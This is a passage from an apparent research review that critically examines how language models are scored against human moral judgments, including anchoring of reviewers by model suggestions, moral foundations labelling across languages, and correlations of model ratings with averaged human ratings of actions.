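When people label a text separately, their agreement is evidence about the text because the text is the main thing they have in common. Reviewers who are shown a suggested label also have that suggestion in common, so they will agree if they all accept it, whether or not it is right. Suppose a program picked one of the seven possible answers at random for each tweet, and each reviewer accepted 99 percent of them without reading the tweets. Any two reviewers would agree on 98 percent of the tweets, and alpha would be about 0.98, but the labels would be worthless. The nine reviewers were surely more careful than that, but we can't tell from their alpha alone.

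These tweets come from a set of 750 that three doctoral students had labelled without suggestions for *A Holistic Framework for Analyzing the COVID-19 Vaccine Debate* (Pacheco, Islam and colleagues, 2022). The students' alpha was 0.61 for the foundations. For the parties' roles, it was 0.83 when calculated character by character, but 0.67 after leaving out the characters that all three had left unmarked. Scoring GPT-4o against these earlier labels would give a more independent measure of its accuracy.

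Suggestions from a person seem to have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues had a second person correct the first person's labels for most articles and label the rest from scratch. Alpha for the type of moral concern was 0.92 with correction and 0.67 with separate labelling. The higher figure mainly shows that the second person changed little.

Explanations may make people more likely to accept a model's labels. When Islam and Goldwasser hid GPT-4o's explanations, its judged accuracy fell from 91 to 65 percent. They conclude that explanations improve annotation, and reviewers said that explanations made the task easier. But if the labels were the same in both conditions, only reviewers' willingness to accept them changed, not their true accuracy. The explanations could have helped reviewers see why a correct label fit, or led them to accept a wrong one. One tweet simply reported the Pentagon's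 vaccine requirement, but GPT-4o's explanation for labelling it "authority" cited safety measures that the tweet did not mention.

### A controlled test of anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured it in 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community health in New York with 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Like moral labels, these themes require interpretation. Five people labelled each excerpt, either unaided or after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. Different groups saw the suggestions as text, as text attributed to AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

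| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the majority label | 0.47 | 0.79 (suggestions as text) |

When raters saw GPT-4's suggestions, its F1 against their labels rose by 32 points, even though its own labels did not change. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gained about as much when raters saw its suggestions instead. The change in human labels would also alter what a researcher concluded about the conversations. The majority of raters found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data when working unaided, and 19 when they saw suggestions. Raters felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

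Some of the increase could be real improvement, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked. People did no worse on the built-in comprehension questions when they had suggestions, so they had not stopped reading. The experiment shows that suggestions make people's labels much closer to the model's, but not how many of the changed labels were wrong. Adding deliberately wrong suggestions would test that directly. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, so the effect may be smaller for the vaccine reviewers.

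Annotators can benefit from a model's suggestions and still label independently if they see the suggestions only after recording their own judgments. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classified texts by attributes of the speaker, used this procedure. The model's output still revealed some omissions. For example, annotators had not linked an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian" to a vegetarian speaker. The procedure also lets researchers measure human agreement on the first answers and then count how many answers people change after seeing the model's.

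## Moral foundations in Chinese and other languages

Most of the raters described so far worked on English text. Skorski and Landowska limited their comparison to English because they lacked suitable moral foundations data from other cultures. When a model agrees less with human labels in another language, either the model is worse at that language or the human labels are less reliable. To find out which, a study needs several native speakers to rate each text and a measure of how well they agree. Few studies outside English report both.

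### Four ways to label Chinese text

Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, compared four methods open to a researcher who has few Chinese labels.

- **Machine translation.** Google Translate turns the Chinese text into English, and English tools label the result. The best of these tools on news was Mformer.
- **A Chinese word list.** C-MFD2 lists Chinese words for each foundation, and the program counts how many of them a text contains.
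- **A multilingual encoder.** XLM-T is a small language model trained on text in many languages, including 198 million tweets. Cheng and Hale trained five yes/no classifiers on the English Twitter, Reddit and news labels, then applied them directly to Chinese. This works only if the model represents sentences with the same meaning similarly in both languages.
- **A large language model.** Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion parameters, received definitions, three examples and permission to name up to three foundations or none. Cheng and Hale also fine-tuned it on the English labels, and then on the same labelled texts machine-translated into Chinese.

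They tested these methods on three sets of texts. The first is a careful Chinese translation of 90 vignettes that psychologists wrote in English, each showing a violation of one foundation. The second has 1,453 scenarios that 202 native Chinese speakers wrote to illustrate the foundations, so the reference label is the foundation the writer intended.

The third dataset has about 7,000 sentences from Chinese news websites, a fifth of which were used for testing. Three native speakers labelled the sentences for China's official "core socialist values", such as patriotism, integrity and the rule of law. Five other people then voted on which moral foundation each category of action belonged to. This second group seems to have labelled categories rather than sentences, so some sentences may have a foundation label that nobody would have chosen after reading them.

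The table gives F1 on the news sentences. For XLM-T, it gives the F1 of the "yes" label.

| | Translation and Mformer | Chinese word list | XLM-T | Llama, prompt only | Llama, English labels | Llama, English and translated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
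| Authority | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Cheng and Hale conclude that large language models outperform the other methods and that translation and word lists fall short. The fully trained Llama leads on every foundation here, but much of its lead comes from the scoring.

### How the scoring favours Llama

Each test text has exactly one reference label, and a method that named several foundations was counted as correct if any of them matched. Naming three of the five foundations at random would therefore be correct 60 percent of the time. The paper's random baseline assumes a single guess and is correct on 27 percent of the news sentences.

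All the test texts have moral content, so the study can't measure how often a method mistakenly finds moral content in neutral text. Several models made this mistake more than any other on English texts.

The scores also seem to leave out texts that a method left unlabelled. One English classifier reached 74 percent accuracy on the scenarios while labelling only 23 percent of them, which would be impossible if the rest counted as errors. Every test text has a foundation, so failing to label a text is always a miss. Multiplying accuracy by the share of texts labelled gives the share of all texts that each method got right.

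| | Vignettes: F1 | All right | Scenarios: F1 | All right | News: F1 | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and Mformer | 0.57 | 58% | 0.69 | 69% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Chinese word list | 0.42 | 16% | 0.73 | 56% | 0.43 | 29% |
| Llama, prompt only | 0.54 | 34% | 0.69 | 65% | 0.53 | 43% |
| Llama, English labels | 0.81 | 34% | 0.82 | 43% | 0.65 | 41% |
| Llama, English and translated labels | 0.86 | 52% | 0.82 | 45% | 0.74 | 54% |

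By this count, translation with Mformer scores well above the fully trained Llama on the scenarios and only four points below it on news. Mformer presumably read the scenarios in their original English, though, so those scores are weak evidence about translation. The word list does much better on the scenarios than on news, perhaps because the list and the scenarios come from the same earlier study.

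Cheng and Hale report a weighted F1 of 0.63 for XLM-T on news and rank it above Mformer, at 0.47. But the two scores aren't comparable, because XLM-T's also gives credit for every sentence that correctly lacks a label. At the label frequencies in this dataset, a program that always answered "no" would average about 0.72 on this measure. If XLM-T's "yes" scores in the first table are weighted by how common each foundation is, as the other methods' scores are, its F1 is about 0.40, below Mformer's.

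The study is therefore weaker evidence for preferring direct labelling to translation than its headline scores suggest. It also never tested Llama on the English translations, so we can't separate the effect of translating the text from the effect of using a different program.

Comparing prompt languages raises a similar problem. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.60 on news with a Chinese prompt and 0.51 with an English one. But it labelled only 63 percent of the sentences with the Chinese prompt, so it was right on about 39 percent of all sentences. With the English prompt, it labelled 86 percent and was right on about 47 percent of all sentences.

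### What training on English labels changed

On news, training on English labels raised Llama's F1 by 14 points for care, 21 for fairness and 5 for loyalty. It left F1 for authority almost unchanged and lowered F1 for sanctity from 0.06 to zero. On the scenarios, it raised F1 for every foundation except sanctity, which fell from 0.71 to 0.68.

The training also reduced the share of scenarios Llama labelled from 93 to 52 percent, probably in part because about 41 percent of the English training examples have no moral label. Adding the machine-translated examples helped most on news, where scores rose to 0.72 for loyalty and 0.43 for sanctity. The sanctity score is imprecise because only about 50 of the test sentences have that label.

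A small number of real Chinese labels did not help in the same way. Cheng and Hale fine-tuned Llama on up to 1,000 labelled Chinese sentences, in batches of 50. Performance dropped at first, and it had still not recovered for care, fairness and sanctity by the end.

Cheng and Hale repeated the experiment on 492 Italian tweets about immigration, labelled by native speakers. F1 with an English prompt fell from 0.46 to 0.39 after training on English labels, and to 0.27 after adding Italian translations. They take this as a sign that the model learns American ideas of loyalty and sanctity from English labels, and note that Catholic values shape how Italians understand sanctity.

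Part of the fall comes from a difference in how many tweets the models labelled. The untrained model labelled 75 percent of the tweets and the trained ones labelled all of them, so the share of all tweets labelled correctly rose from 36 percent to 44 percent and then fell to 37 percent. The Italian training also made only one pass through the data, compared with three for Chinese. The F1 for loyalty is harder to explain, because it fell from 0.57 to 0.25 and then 0.04 even though the trained models labelled every tweet.

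### Cultural values the models missed

Cheng and Hale read 100 mislabelled news sentences, focusing on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Translation had lost information in three ways. It rendered idioms literally, including one for staging an accident to claim compensation. It missed implied meanings, turning an expression for favouring someone into "look towards". It also lost political euphemisms, so a sentence about civil servants no longer seemed to be about them.

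Llama, which read the Chinese directly, handled idioms better but still differed from the human labels in several recurring ways:

- Sentences about filial piety, the duty to respect and look after one's parents, had the human label authority. Llama often chose only care.
- Sentences about government and officials tended to have the label loyalty, where Llama chose authority or fairness.
- Sentences about corrupt politicians or model civil servants often had the label sanctity, which Llama rarely gave.

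The first difference looks cultural. The prompt defines authority through leadership, deference to prestigious figures and respect for tradition, but doesn't mention parents, so a reader who knew only that definition could reasonably choose care. The other two are less clearly cultural, because they may come from the vote that assigned whole categories to foundations. If the voters placed honest government under sanctity, every sentence in that category would carry that label, and a reader couldn't infer it from the sentence alone. The sample contains only errors, so it doesn't show how often Llama labeled such sentences correctly.

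### Chinese raters and models on the same posts

Cheng and Hale don't report how well human raters agree, so their study can't show whether any method matches a native speaker. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement among three trained undergraduates who labelled 25,671 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts about protecting animals. Of all the posts, 55 percent were non-moral.

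GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.60 against the raters' labels, Llama 3 had 0.56 and Qwen 2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 0.38. Qwen's score was low mainly because it found only 32 percent of the human labels. About 75 percent of the labels it did assign matched the raters', the highest precision of the three, so it seems to have required stronger evidence than the raters did.

These results don't show whether GPT-4 matches a Chinese rater, because the human figures are kappas and the models' figures are F1 scores. The raters also discussed their disagreements and kept only the most important label for each post, so a model that gave a reasonable second label would lose points. Several of the paper's tables for individual foundations repeat one another's figures, so the overall scores are safer to use.

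### Two bilingual raters and five models

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) compared people and models on one scale in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, which mainly studies whether models judge moral dilemmas differently in English and Chinese. To interpret the differences, they had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate each dilemma from −2 to +2 on six foundations, with fairness split into equality and proportionality, and used the median of the five ratings.

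To check these ratings, two authors fluent in English and Chinese rated 20 stories in both languages, 40 cases in all, without seeing the models' ratings. They used the same instructions as the models and had no practice round. The table gives rank correlations, and its last column gives the share of cases in which the two people's average was within one point of the models' median.

| | Between the two people | People's average and models' median | Within one point |
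|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.98 | 0.65 | 78% |
| Authority | 0.73 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Proportionality | 0.69 | 0.13 | 83% |
| Loyalty | 0.64 | 0.28 | 90% |
| Purity | 0.57 | 0.39 | 88% |
| Equality | 0.41 | −0.27 | 93% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the last column that the models' median tracks human judgment. The correlations support this less strongly. On equality, model and human ratings were within a point of each other in 93 percent of cases, yet they were negatively correlated. This can happen when most ratings are close to zero, as with the Schwartz ratings of social media posts.

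On every foundation, the two human raters agreed with each other more closely than their average rating agreed with the models, even though averaging normally raises a correlation. The gap on care is too large to be due to chance, even if the two versions of each story are counted as one case. The other correlations are too imprecise to rank the foundations.

However, Li and colleagues deliberately made the sample hard by choosing more of the stories on which the models disagreed with one another or changed their verdict between languages. This probably lowers the models' agreement with people more than it lowers people's agreement with each other. The two raters had also worked on the same project, which may have raised their agreement.

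Individual models sometimes did much better than the median. On purity, Gemini had a weighted kappa of 0.62 with the average of the two human raters, slightly above the 0.58 between the raters themselves, while OpenAI's o4-mini had −0.05. Because the comparison covered five models and 40 cases, the best model on each foundation ranked first partly by chance.

The published figures combine the two languages, so they don't show whether the models rate Chinese stories less well than English ones. The largest single gap between people and models was on a Chinese story, where the people rated purity −2 and the models' median rating was +2. Li and colleagues had to divide authority into family and institutional authority, because the English stories were mostly about families and the Chinese ones about institutions. This separates filial piety from loyalty to institutions, two of the subjects on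 which Llama and the Chinese news labels differed.

### English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese tweets

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,000 tweets in four languages, mainly from hate speech datasets. Native speakers gave each tweet up to three of the ten virtue and vice labels or marked it non-moral, and highlighted the words that justified each label. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tweets with three different prompts. As in the Chinese study, the scoring was lenient, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the human labels. The ranges show macro-F1 across the three prompts.

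| | Tweets | Raters per tweet | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 704 | 1 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Italian | 621 | 1 | 0.34–0.38 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Persian | 608 | 1 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Portuguese | 1,067 | 2 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.23–0.32 |

Trager and colleagues attribute lower scores in Persian and Portuguese to the models' difficulty with under-represented languages. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Both models should score highest in English, but Llama scored slightly higher in Persian with every prompt, and GPT-4o mini scored higher in Portuguese.

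The languages also differ in ways unrelated to the model's skill. The Portuguese tweets are about the resignation of a Brazilian justice minister, while the English ones come mostly from a general collection of offensive tweets. Each of the other three languages had only one rater, so a low score may reflect that person's habits. Similarly, if the Italian rater happened to apply the categories much as the models do, the models would score well on Italian for that reason.

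Only the Portuguese tweets allow a comparison with human agreement. Cohen's kappa between the two raters was at least 0.61 for every label. F1 is never lower than kappa for a yes/no label, so one rater scored against the other would have an F1 of at least 0.61 on each label. The best model result was 0.32, even with lenient scoring. The raters' agreement was higher because they discussed their disagreements before the final figures were calculated, but the gap is so large that the models probably do fall short. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones could do better.

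### English labels on Polish text

Translation can also go in the other direction, from labelled English texts to a language without them. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 posts from the Reddit and Twitter corpora into Polish, for about $200. He then trained the same kind of simple classifier on the English and the Polish versions and compared how well each classifier predicted the original labels.

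AUC was only slightly lower for the Polish versions than for the English ones. On Reddit, it fell by 0.001 to 0.010 for four of the five foundations and by 0.016 for authority. On Twitter, it fell by 0.010 to 0.019, again most for authority. In the reported comparisons, a larger, fully fine-tuned classifier also scored within 0.02 across the two languages. The small gaps on tweets from hate speech research are less informative, because the simple classifier was close to chance on those tweets even in English.

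This is good evidence that the translations preserve the cues behind the English raters' labels. It doesn't show that Polish speakers would assign the same labels, because none relabelled the posts. Skórski suggests that the gap is larger for authority because Polish culture expresses it differently. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Americans supplied the labels and Polish speakers wrote none of the posts. The translation or the classifier may have lost more of the cues for authority.

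The Polish and Chinese results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Skórski tested whether translated text keeps its English labels, while Cheng and Hale tested whether tools built on English labels can reproduce Chinese ones. Even if a translation keeps every cue an American rater relied on, the rater's labels can leave out the authority a Chinese reader would see in a story about caring for a parent.

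### Weak models and weak labels

In one case, from a dataset of moral dilemmas, a low score almost certainly comes from the models. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, had three crowdworkers per dilemma choose between two actions in each of six languages. The dilemmas were machine-translated from English, so only the answers are native. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, scored 13 open-weight models against the majority choice in each language. F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

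Across the dataset, people chose the two actions about equally often. If that also holds within each language, random guessing would score about 0.50, and a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33. Unreliable human labels pull a score towards 0.50 but not below it, so the Hindi result suggests that many models defaulted to one answer. The Arabic score could come from weak models, disagreement among crowdworkers, or both. These scores concern which action people prefer, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would label moral foundations.

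Comparisons of models with native raters of moral foundations are therefore scarce:

- For Chinese and Portuguese, there are human agreement figures and model scores on the same texts, though on different measures.
- For Italian and Persian, there are native labels and model scores but no reported agreement between raters.
- For Polish, the labels come from English-speaking raters.
- For Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, none of these studies compares models with people on foundation labels. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) covers all of these except Hindi, but compares models' own questionnaire answers with people's. The Russian value study described earlier used Schwartz values, and a study with Slovene-centred models concerns the acceptability of actions.

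Trager and colleagues describe only two of the languages with foundation labels here as low-resource, Persian and Brazilian Portuguese. None of these comparisons includes an African language.

Researchers may be able to calculate some of the missing human baselines without new labelling. Three people labelled each Weibo post, and eight people worked on the Italian tweets. If their individual labels are available, researchers could use a current model to repeat the leave-one-out comparison that Bulla and colleagues made for English.

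## Ratings of how acceptable an action is

Studies of moral acceptability usually average many people's ratings of an action and check how closely a model's ratings follow the average. Models often follow it very closely, and more closely than most individual people would. But a model can do this and still miss details that change the verdict, give different reasons from people's, or fail to reflect how much people disagree.

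### GPT-3.5 and 464 scenarios

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result. The researchers took 464 short scenarios from five published psychology papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. They gave text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, 16 other scenarios as examples and then had it rate the 464 from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

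The team had expected GPT-3.5 to do badly, and described the result as "just one anecdote". They also found cases where it differed from people. For example, unlike people, GPT-3.5 did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

The scenarios may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, since the five papers appeared between 2015 and 2022. Dillion and colleagues checked whether the model had memorised them. These checks only partly address the concern, because a model could match human ratings of a sentence about cheating in an exam without having seen that sentence, if its training text contained thousands of similar ones.

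Dillion and colleagues expect language models to reproduce the judgments of Western English speakers most accurately, and note that most models represent Americans over 65 and very religious people poorly. In one of the five datasets, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated above 0.93 with the average ratings of men, women and several age groups. This shows that the overall result doesn't depend on one group, but not that GPT-3.5 can reproduce differences between the groups. If the groups' averages are nearly identical, one set of ratings will correlate highly with all of them.

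Dillion and colleagues thought perhaps the most important limit was that a model can act as only a single participant. It tends to give one typical opinion, where a sample of people would give a range. They therefore suggested using models to try out ideas and test materials, and adjusting one's expectations only slightly based on a model's answers.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, accept these modest uses but argue that they fall well short of replacing human participants. If a model gives a surprising answer to a new scenario, a researcher has to ask people to find out whether they would answer the same way or the model has made a mistake. More accurate models would not fully solve this, they argue, because moral opinion changes. A model's training text reflects opinion over some past period, and American attitudes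 to gay rights, for example, shifted quickly in the 2000s.

### What a correlation with an average shows

What a correlation of 0.95 means depends on how well people's ratings correlate with one another. Suppose each person's ratings have a variance of 1 and any two people's ratings correlate at r. We can then split each rating into a shared part, with variance r, and a personal part, with variance 1 − r, that is uncorrelated from person to person.

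1. When a study averages k people, the shared part stays whole and the personal parts partly cancel. The variance of the average is r + (1 − r) / k.
2. Another person has only the shared part in common with this average, so their covariance with it is r. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of r / √(r + (1 − r) / k).
3. A perfect predictor of the underlying average would give exactly the shared part. Its covariance with the average is also r, but its own variance is only r, so its correlation is √(r / (r + (1 − r) / k)).

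If r is 0.3 and k is 30, the average has a variance of 0.3 + 0.7 / 30, or 0.323, and a standard deviation of 0.569. One person's ratings then correlate with the average at 0.3 / 0.569, or 0.53, while the perfect predictor's correlate at √(0.3 / 0.323), or 0.96. Correlations between individuals can be lower than 0.3. When people rated Schwartz values in social media posts, two people's rankings correlated at only 0.20.

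The last column of the table adds a mediocre model, whose ratings correlate at 0.7 with the underlying average.

| People averaged (r = 0.3) | One other person | Perfect predictor | Mediocre model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The mediocre model explains only half the variation in the underlying average, but it still predicts that average better than a typical person does in every row, because each person's own views pull their ratings further from it. In this example, the model does about as well as the average of two people's ratings.

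Even the perfect predictor would not capture how people differ. If half of a group rates an action 1 and the other half rates it 5, the perfect predictor gives it a 3, the same score it gives an action that everyone rates 3. A model can therefore match the average better than every individual does without reproducing any of the disagreement between them.

### Small changes of wording

Two people's ratings will correlate much more strongly than 0.3 if the scenarios include both clearly good and clearly bad actions. A model can then correlate highly with human ratings just by telling good actions from bad ones. A replication of the 2023 result shows how easy this can be.

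In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios, changing few words but altering the meaning. For example, a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on millions of answers from psychology experiments.

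On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.99, which replicates the earlier finding. But the average human rating for each of these scenarios was either below −1.9 or above +2.3, so a rater who could only answer "good" or "bad" would have reached 0.99.

The published means and standard deviations also give an estimate of how well people's ratings correlate with one another. Differences between scenarios account for about 76 percent of the variance in ratings of the original scenarios, and differences between people rating the same scenario account for the rest, so two people's ratings would correlate at about 0.76. On the reworded scenarios, they would correlate at only about 0.24. By the formula above, one person's ratings would correlate with the average of a large group at about 0.87 on the original scenarios and 0.49 on the reworded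 ones. These estimates are probably slightly low, because they count people's general harshness or leniency as disagreement.

| Correlation with people's average | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| One person (estimated) | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| People's average for the original wording | 1.00 | 0.54 |

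Because the models' correlations fell on the reworded scenarios, Schröder and colleagues conclude that models do not simulate human psychology. But people also disagreed about those scenarios, partly because some are bizarre (in one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens), and the models still match the average rating about as well as one person is estimated to. They score far below a perfect predictor, though, which would reach about 0.99.

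The last row of the table is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. A rater who ignored the rewording and repeated people's original averages would have scored 0.54, slightly more than either GPT model. GPT-4o-mini seems to have done nearly that, because its ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.99. Rewording shifted people's average rating by 2.2 points per scenario and GPT-4o-mini's rating by 0.4. GPT-4o-mini rated shaving the elder −3.82, where people gave 0.48, and rated a campaign to release "rightfully convicted" prisoners 3.81, where people gave −1.35. Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted more, by about 1.2 points on average. All four models are old or derive from a 2024 model, and a current model might respond to most of these substitutions. The result still shows that a model can reach a correlation of 0.99 on familiar scenarios even if its ratings barely change when the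 meaning does.

### Models give more extreme scores than people's average

Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Matthew Grizzard compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. Across the 60 situations, one model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

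Some of this comes from comparing a single answer with an average. A group's average reaches the end of the scale only if everyone gives the most extreme score, so a few dissenters pull it towards the middle. Averages can also be fractions, whereas one person choosing whole numbers on a nine-point scale can give only nine different scores. In Schröder and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini rated the good actions 3.7 on average and the bad ones −3.9, while people's averages were 3.0 and −2.7. Many individuals may well have given ratings as extreme as the model's. To check, researchers would have to compare the model's ratings with the most common human answer as well as the mean.

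The gaps are harder to explain this way when they depend on the kind of violation. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models from several companies with the average human ratings that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015 for short vignettes, each describing a violation. The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. In moral foundations theory, this pattern matches a liberal outlook. Harding and colleagues' point about changing opinion applies here, however. The human ratings were about ten years old, so some of the gap could come from changes in people's views since then.

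### Actions shown with an image

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers actions whose acceptability can depend on a picture. The dataset pairs 8,444 images with 21,977 possible actions, mostly two or three per image. Three English-speaking raters from the US and UK scored each action from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) and marked whether they based the score on the text, the image or both. For example, raters found accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger neutral, though it sounds risky, because the picture showed an overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight.

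Park and colleagues tested six models that accept images, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They first used NDCG@5, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. Every model scored between 0.93 and 0.95, but a model can score this high and still make ranking errors. In a common version of the measure, a model that puts two actions rated 4 and 3 in the wrong order still scores 0.94.

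They then looked at pairs of actions for the same image whose average human ratings were at least one point apart, and counted how often a model gave the higher rating to the action that people had rated higher. A tie counted as half a correct answer, so guessing would score 0.50.

| | Correct order |
|---|---|
| One rater, scored against the other two | 0.72 |
| Best model and prompt (Qwen3-VL, asked to reason first) | 0.62 |
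| GPT-5.2, best prompt | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, best prompt | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.60 |

The models do only slightly better than guessing, and a human rater does clearly better than all of them. The human score is rather low for pairs a full point apart, and it could still be slightly too high, because each rater's own scores may have helped decide which pairs counted as clear. But the best model's margin of error (0.55 to 0.67) is entirely below the human one (0.71 to 0.73). When the team left out the actions that raters disagreed about most, the human score rose to as much as 0.80, and the best model still scored lower.

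The models seem to rely too much on the written action. They were 4 to 12 points less accurate on pairs where people had used different sources for the two judgments, such as the image for one and the text for the other. When asked to reason first, models often described the image but reached a verdict that followed from the text alone. In cases where people had relied on the image, another model judged that 54 to 79 percent of the verdicts either followed from the text alone in this way or had no clear grounds. That model agreed with people on only 71.5 percent of a sample, so these percentages are approximate. When the team blanked out images that a model's explanation seemed to depend on, the model's rating often stayed the same.

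This study also used a model during rating. If the model's prediction differed from a rater's score by at least one point, the software asked the rater to confirm the score. This happened for about a quarter of the actions, but raters changed only 366 scores, fewer than 2 percent of the total. Any influence the model had on the scores was therefore much weaker than in the anchoring experiment on conversation themes.

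### Adding an emotion to the scenario

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a narrator's mood changes the verdict on an otherwise identical action. They took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two more versions of each, one with a positive emotion and the other with a negative emotion. For example, a person buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated the action's acceptability in every version from 1 to 7, and four people rated all three versions of 100 situations.

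| Average change in rating | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Qwen-3 (8B) | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that models' ratings shift systematically with the emotion and people's do not. The evidence is good for the smallest models. Ratings from Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters moved by more than a point in each direction, while no person's average moved by more than 0.85. For the stronger models, the human sample is too small to show a difference. With a negative emotion, one person's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. With four people who vary this much, the margin of error is about 0.7 points either way, and the shifts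 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini fall well within that margin.

The people also saw all three versions of each situation, while the models rated each version separately. A person who notices that only the mood has changed may decide to ignore it or start to wonder what it reveals. Showing each person only one version, as Schröder and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

Averages over all negative emotions also hide differences between them. Remorse raised the models' ratings substantially, while anger and disgust lowered them. These shifts are not always mistakes. Rating an action as more acceptable when the person regrets it is sensible, because that person has at least recognised that something was wrong with it.

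### Rating an argument's content instead of the action

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit more people. Models rated direct personal harm as more acceptable when they discussed a dilemma with one or two copies of themselves than when they judged it alone. People rated the models' arguments about the dilemmas, which is a different task from rating the actions.

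To check that the models' scores reflected their reasoning, the team showed a sample of the arguments to 112 Americans. Two people rated how strongly each argument supported a utilitarian approach, which judges actions by their overall consequences. The average of their two ratings correlated at 0.58 with the model's acceptability score for the action.

Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this result as moderately strong alignment with human moral intuitions. But the raters labelled what each argument expressed, not whether they agreed with it, so the result is better evidence that the models' scores fit the models' own arguments.

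A correlation of 0.58 may be quite good for content labelling. If two crowdworkers correlate at 0.3, a perfect predictor would correlate at only 0.68 with the average of their ratings, as the earlier table shows. The correlations for each type of dilemma range from 0.70 for indirect harm to −0.39 for one set of questions about using people as a means, but the −0.39 comes from just six arguments.

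### The same verdict for different reasons

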